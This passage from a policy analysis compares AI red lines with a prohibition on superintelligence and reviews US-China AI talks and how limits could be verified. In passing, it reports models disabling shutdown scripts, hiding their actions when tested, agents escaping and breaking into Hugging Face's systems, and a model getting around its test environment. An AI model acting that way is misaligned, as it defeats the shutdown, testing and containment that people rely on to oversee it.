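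The answer is less certain if the laboratory only wants a better coding assistant. That aim is acceptable, but on Mowshowitz's reading the project becomes unacceptable once there is a substantial chance that the next model will be superintelligent. Someone would have to estimate that chance for each generation of models.

The example also shows a weakness in the red line. Zeng told the Sanders panel that AI systems may process information too fast for people to identify a risk in time. Engineers can still approve a design they no longer understand, so the laboratory could comply with the Beijing line even after human review had stopped providing any protection. The prohibition doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on the quality of the review.

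The prohibition does not apply to a narrow system that is limited to chemistry and helps anyone who asks to design new nerve agents, because that system can't outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Beijing line on weapons forbids it, regardless of how much public support it has.

Each remedy therefore addresses a danger that the other misses, and supporting both today is consistent. They would conflict if the prohibition were lifted. A system that beats all humans at most cognitive tasks could almost certainly carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, and the Beijing line forbids any system with that ability. Read strictly, the red lines would still forbid superintelligence even after scientists had agreed that it was safe and the public had accepted it.

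Supporters of both could avoid this by limiting what a system does rather than what it is able to do, an approach the scientists moved toward in Shanghai in 2025. The rules could then allow a superintelligence that was able to attack a power grid, provided it never did so. But this change would have a serious drawback, because conduct is harder to verify before release than ability. The problem affects Zeng most, since he is the one who hopes that a superintelligence will eventually arrive.

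### Why someone would sign both

The dates don't fit well with one possible explanation, that the scientists see red lines as a first step and a prohibition as the next. Zeng backed a pause in 2023, a year before the Beijing lines existed. Six months after the call for a prohibition, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the narrower London statement on misuse, as Tsinghua University confirms. The explanation does suit Xue's preference for starting with imperfect rules and improving them, but he has not said that those rules should lead to a prohibition.

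They may instead regard the prohibition as one more red line, though an unusual one that can be lifted. Zeng's remarks fit this view best. He told the Sanders panel, "We don't need a superintelligence to bring catastrophic risk right now", because people already misunderstand the AI they have. He has separate reasons for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, so he wants a limit on each danger, even if he doesn't call the second limit a "red line".

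The signatures might also express general alarm more than support for a particular policy. This would match FLI's stated aim, and there is a Chinese precedent. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 pause letter, but according to Logogram, he said in mid-2025 that the right response to the risks was to speed up defences, not slow AI down. Yao's record seems to fit this reading best, since he has warned about extinction for years without publicly arguing for a ban. There is too little evidence to interpret Zhang Ya-Qin's and Xue's signatures with any confidence, but general alarm is the safest reading because it assumes the least about views they have not explained.

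## Red lines as a basis for agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China are more likely to agree on red lines than on a ban on superintelligence, because a ban would require each government to give up, perhaps for decades, the most powerful thing its AI industry might build. Chinese policy scholars who want a deal with Washington mostly argue for narrow limits, but these mainly concern how states and criminals use AI and seldom what a laboratory may build.

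### Brian Tse's case

Tse made the case for red lines to ministers at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the remarks that Concordia AI published, he argued that governments should take precautions before they have proof of danger, because the stakes are high and nobody knows how fast general-purpose AI will advance. Governments would first agree on the risks that no country should tolerate. He offered as models the five Beijing lines and the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China had both signed in 2023. A network of testing bodies, covering every country with frontier developers, would then watch for models approaching a line. Crossing a threshold would trigger an agreed response, such as compulsory safety research and human oversight "until proven safe".

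That last step resembles a conditional prohibition, but it begins only after tests have found a danger, so a government gives up very little on the day it signs. This is probably the main political attraction of red lines. It also means that red lines depend on tests that can detect the danger. Tse told the ministers that China already had some of the necessary testers: a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories were working on cybersecurity and related threats, and academic groups were studying model autonomy and dangerous chemistry and biology.

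Xue Lan appealed to shared interest when he spoke on Senator Sanders's panel two years later. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he said, according to Tsinghua University, and he proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols. None of these is a red line, although a standard could contain one. He blamed the weakness of international efforts so far on uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitical rivalry. Red lines help with the uncertainty, since two governments can refuse to tolerate a catastrophe without agreeing on how likely it is. They help much less with the speed of the technology. In only two years, the IDAIS scientists went from forbidding serious cyberattack abilities to managing who gets them.

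### What other Chinese specialists want

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, and Chinese specialists published a burst of advice about it. Concordia AI summarises their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, and says these views help shape the domestic debate but are not government policy. The table below draws on that survey and, for Xiao Qian, on a later essay.

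| Who | Main proposals | Red lines, a ban or dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying, Tsinghua | Cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI | Cooperation only |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua | Voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities, emergency contact points, shared testing methods | Close to red lines, but on use |
| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua | Mutually acceptable limits on AI in nuclear command, later extended to other nuclear powers | Red lines on use; he calls a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic |
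| Cai Cuihong, Fudan | Limits on AI in nuclear command, exchange of incident reports and testing methods | Red lines on use |
| Zhao Hai, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Revival of official talks | Dialogue only |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank | A governance framework driven by China and the United States | Cooperation only |

No one listed in the table calls for a ban on superintelligence. Sun and Cai use "red lines" for rules on AI in nuclear command, which would bind governments and their armed forces. Both also want the two countries to work on loss of control, but neither proposes a limit on model capabilities.

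Xiao (2026) makes the fullest of these arguments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She thinks misuse by terrorists and criminals offers the clearest opening for cooperation, and suggests that the two governments agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect. For malfunctions of advanced systems, the danger that the Beijing red lines on replication and deception address, she proposes common testing methods, incident reports and responsible release practices. The difference makes political sense because both governments fear terrorists with powerful models, whereas limits on what models can do would restrict their own companies.

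Cai adds that China would exchange information as an equal but would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. Her research centre at Fudan University judged that the May summit mattered for AI because it could lead to a shared understanding of "bottom lines", not because it would settle existing differences.

### The Chinese government's position

Official Chinese documents have moved closer to the scientists' language since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the change through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's internet regulator oversees. According to the first edition, from September 2024, nobody could rule out that future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Self-copying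 and power seeking were on the Beijing list six months earlier. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control.

The latest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats some of these dangers as no longer hypothetical. Published by China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, it cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, or hid what they had done when they noticed a test. The committee also sees AI starting to improve itself at an accelerating pace. It says this calls for attention and vigilance, which is much weaker than a red line against self-improvement. It wants research into common rules for catastrophic risks, but it also calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The framework does not have the force of law. The Carnegie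 Endowment (2025) described the previous edition as non-binding, though it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

Xi Jinping made safety one of the four parts of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Xiao, Xi asked countries to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to keep AI "always under human control". Official documents now repeat the phrase constantly, but a government can endorse the principle without restraining anyone, because a laboratory that builds ever stronger systems under close supervision can say that it is keeping them under human control.

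The most alarming official text is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published on 16 November under the name Qing Yuan. The author sees signs that frontier models are already escaping human constraints, and warns that AI could develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

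The *Qiushi* author also asks for safety red lines that nobody may cross (不可逾越的安全红线), which is the closest any of these official texts comes to the scientists' appeals. But in the same sentence the author asks for room for industry to experiment, and the essay names no specific line. The author thinks broad agreement is unlikely soon and would therefore leave the hardest limits until later, building trust first through less sensitive work such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.

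Beijing has shown no such interest in slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a worldwide "pacing" of frontier AI that would need China's cooperation. The Straits Times reported that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

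Part of the objection is to who asked for a slowdown. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that Beijing prefers a framework led by the United Nations and says no country or company can solve the problem alone. Beijing might be more receptive to a slowdown negotiated there, but no official Chinese text found so far endorses a slowdown on any terms, or a prohibition on superintelligence. Some advisers also think the danger is remote. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control of human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

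### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China already share one red line on AI, which is that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons. Concordia AI recounts that officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on AI in May 2024, and that the countries agreed on the importance of this human control later that year. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. The agreement is a political understanding, not a treaty, and has no inspections. It limits how the two states use AI, so it is not a precedent for limiting what an AI system can do.

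Official talks on AI risks then stopped for two years. They resumed in September 2026 as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's written version of these commitments. The two texts are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", but the agreement contains no promise about superintelligence as the scientists use the term.

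An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack. Xiao worries about this kind of mistake. A channel would let officials explain what had happened, but it would not oblige a laboratory to contain its agents better.

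The November 2026 promises are weaker because they were spoken. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs quotes him. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

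China's written account contains neither promise. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the report doesn't record Trump's agreement or mention the next round of the AI dialogue, which the governments had planned for November. Trump had meanwhile rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). "Joint guardrails" could therefore mean red lines, shared tests or just more talks. Bessent's version is more definite and, if the governments wrote it down, would extend the nuclear understanding to every military decision that uses AI.

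### Trust and the American lead

The four scientists signed the appeals as individuals and do not speak for Beijing, so their support for a prohibition is not a Chinese offer. That matters less for red lines, because Chinese official documents now describe several of the same dangers. Unofficial talks have also helped prepare for an agreement. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. Xiao thinks the remaining obstacles are "less technical than political".

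Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts that talks will improve the politics. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he expected Beijing to negotiate in bad faith on AI safety. He wants narrow talks combined with maximum pressure from export controls, to change Beijing's calculations. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, criticises a similar approach from Anthropic. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he argues that technical talks on safety will become harder if Washington publicly describes Chinese progress as a product of theft and loopholes. So far, American controls on the most advanced chips have neither kept China out of talks nor produced any limits on AI.

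MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would settle for less than red lines. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they recommend a modest exchange of technical practices rather than anything like an arms-control deal, and would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. That might make the talks last longer, but the two governments would not be negotiating limits.

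Whether red lines would weaken the United States' lead depends on the line. The leading country would give up almost nothing by accepting a rule against helping terrorists make weapons. It may even gain, because anyone, anywhere could misuse a Chinese model as capable as its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models to soon match the American ones that had found security flaws experts had missed for decades.

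A rule on self-improvement, however, would most disadvantage whichever country was furthest ahead in automating AI research. It would also hamper Chinese developers such as Zhipu, which wants its next system to train itself. Both governments therefore have reason to refuse it, even though it is the most likely of the five Beijing lines to delay superintelligence.

### Checking inside a rival's laboratory

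Enforcing a limit on AI models' abilities requires testing them. Neither government is likely to let the other's experts examine its best unreleased models, because the results would reveal how advanced its laboratories are and the access could help spies copy the models.

Loose wording would make cheating easier. In 2015 the two countries promised not to hack for business secrets "with the intent of" helping their companies. ChinaTalk treats the failure of that promise as a warning for AI talks, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. The Beijing red line on self-improvement has a similar weakness, because a laboratory accused of breaking it could say that humans had approved the work and helped with it.

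Open release solves part of the problem, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models and foreigners can test them without Beijing's permission. When the British AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in August 2026, the model got around the restrictions of its test environment, The Straits Times reported. But outsiders can run these tests only after a model's release, and they can't test systems that a company keeps for itself. The leading American developers also keep their best models closed, so China can't test them in the same way and would probably want equivalent access in return.

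Critics add that Chinese developers publish few results from their own safety tests. Independent tests provide some of the missing information. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors frontier models, and in August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. China's standards let developers commission outside assessments, but the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. A compromise that might be workable is for each country to test its own models by a shared method and exchange the results, much as Tse suggested in Seoul. Neither country would have to open its laboratories, although each would still have to trust the other's testers.

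MIRI, which wants a halt, proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training. Scale would be measured by how much computation a developer uses, which is easier to check than what a model can do or what its makers intend. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could track the chips and check how they are used.

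However, the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its abilities. As methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit unless they also restricted research, which is much harder to police. A small model trained on dangerous biology could cross the Beijing red line on weapons while staying under the limit, and a large, harmless model could exceed it. A training limit is therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on superintelligence than to enforcing red lines.

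MIRI reads Chinese statements about AI risk as signs of support for an international halt. That reading suits MIRI's aims, and the official texts don't justify it. They favour human control and, in *Qiushi*, red lines, but the standards committee still puts innovation first. A limit agreed now would also leave American developers with the stronger models, and Chinese critics of Amodei's proposal would probably see such a limit as another attempt to hold China back.
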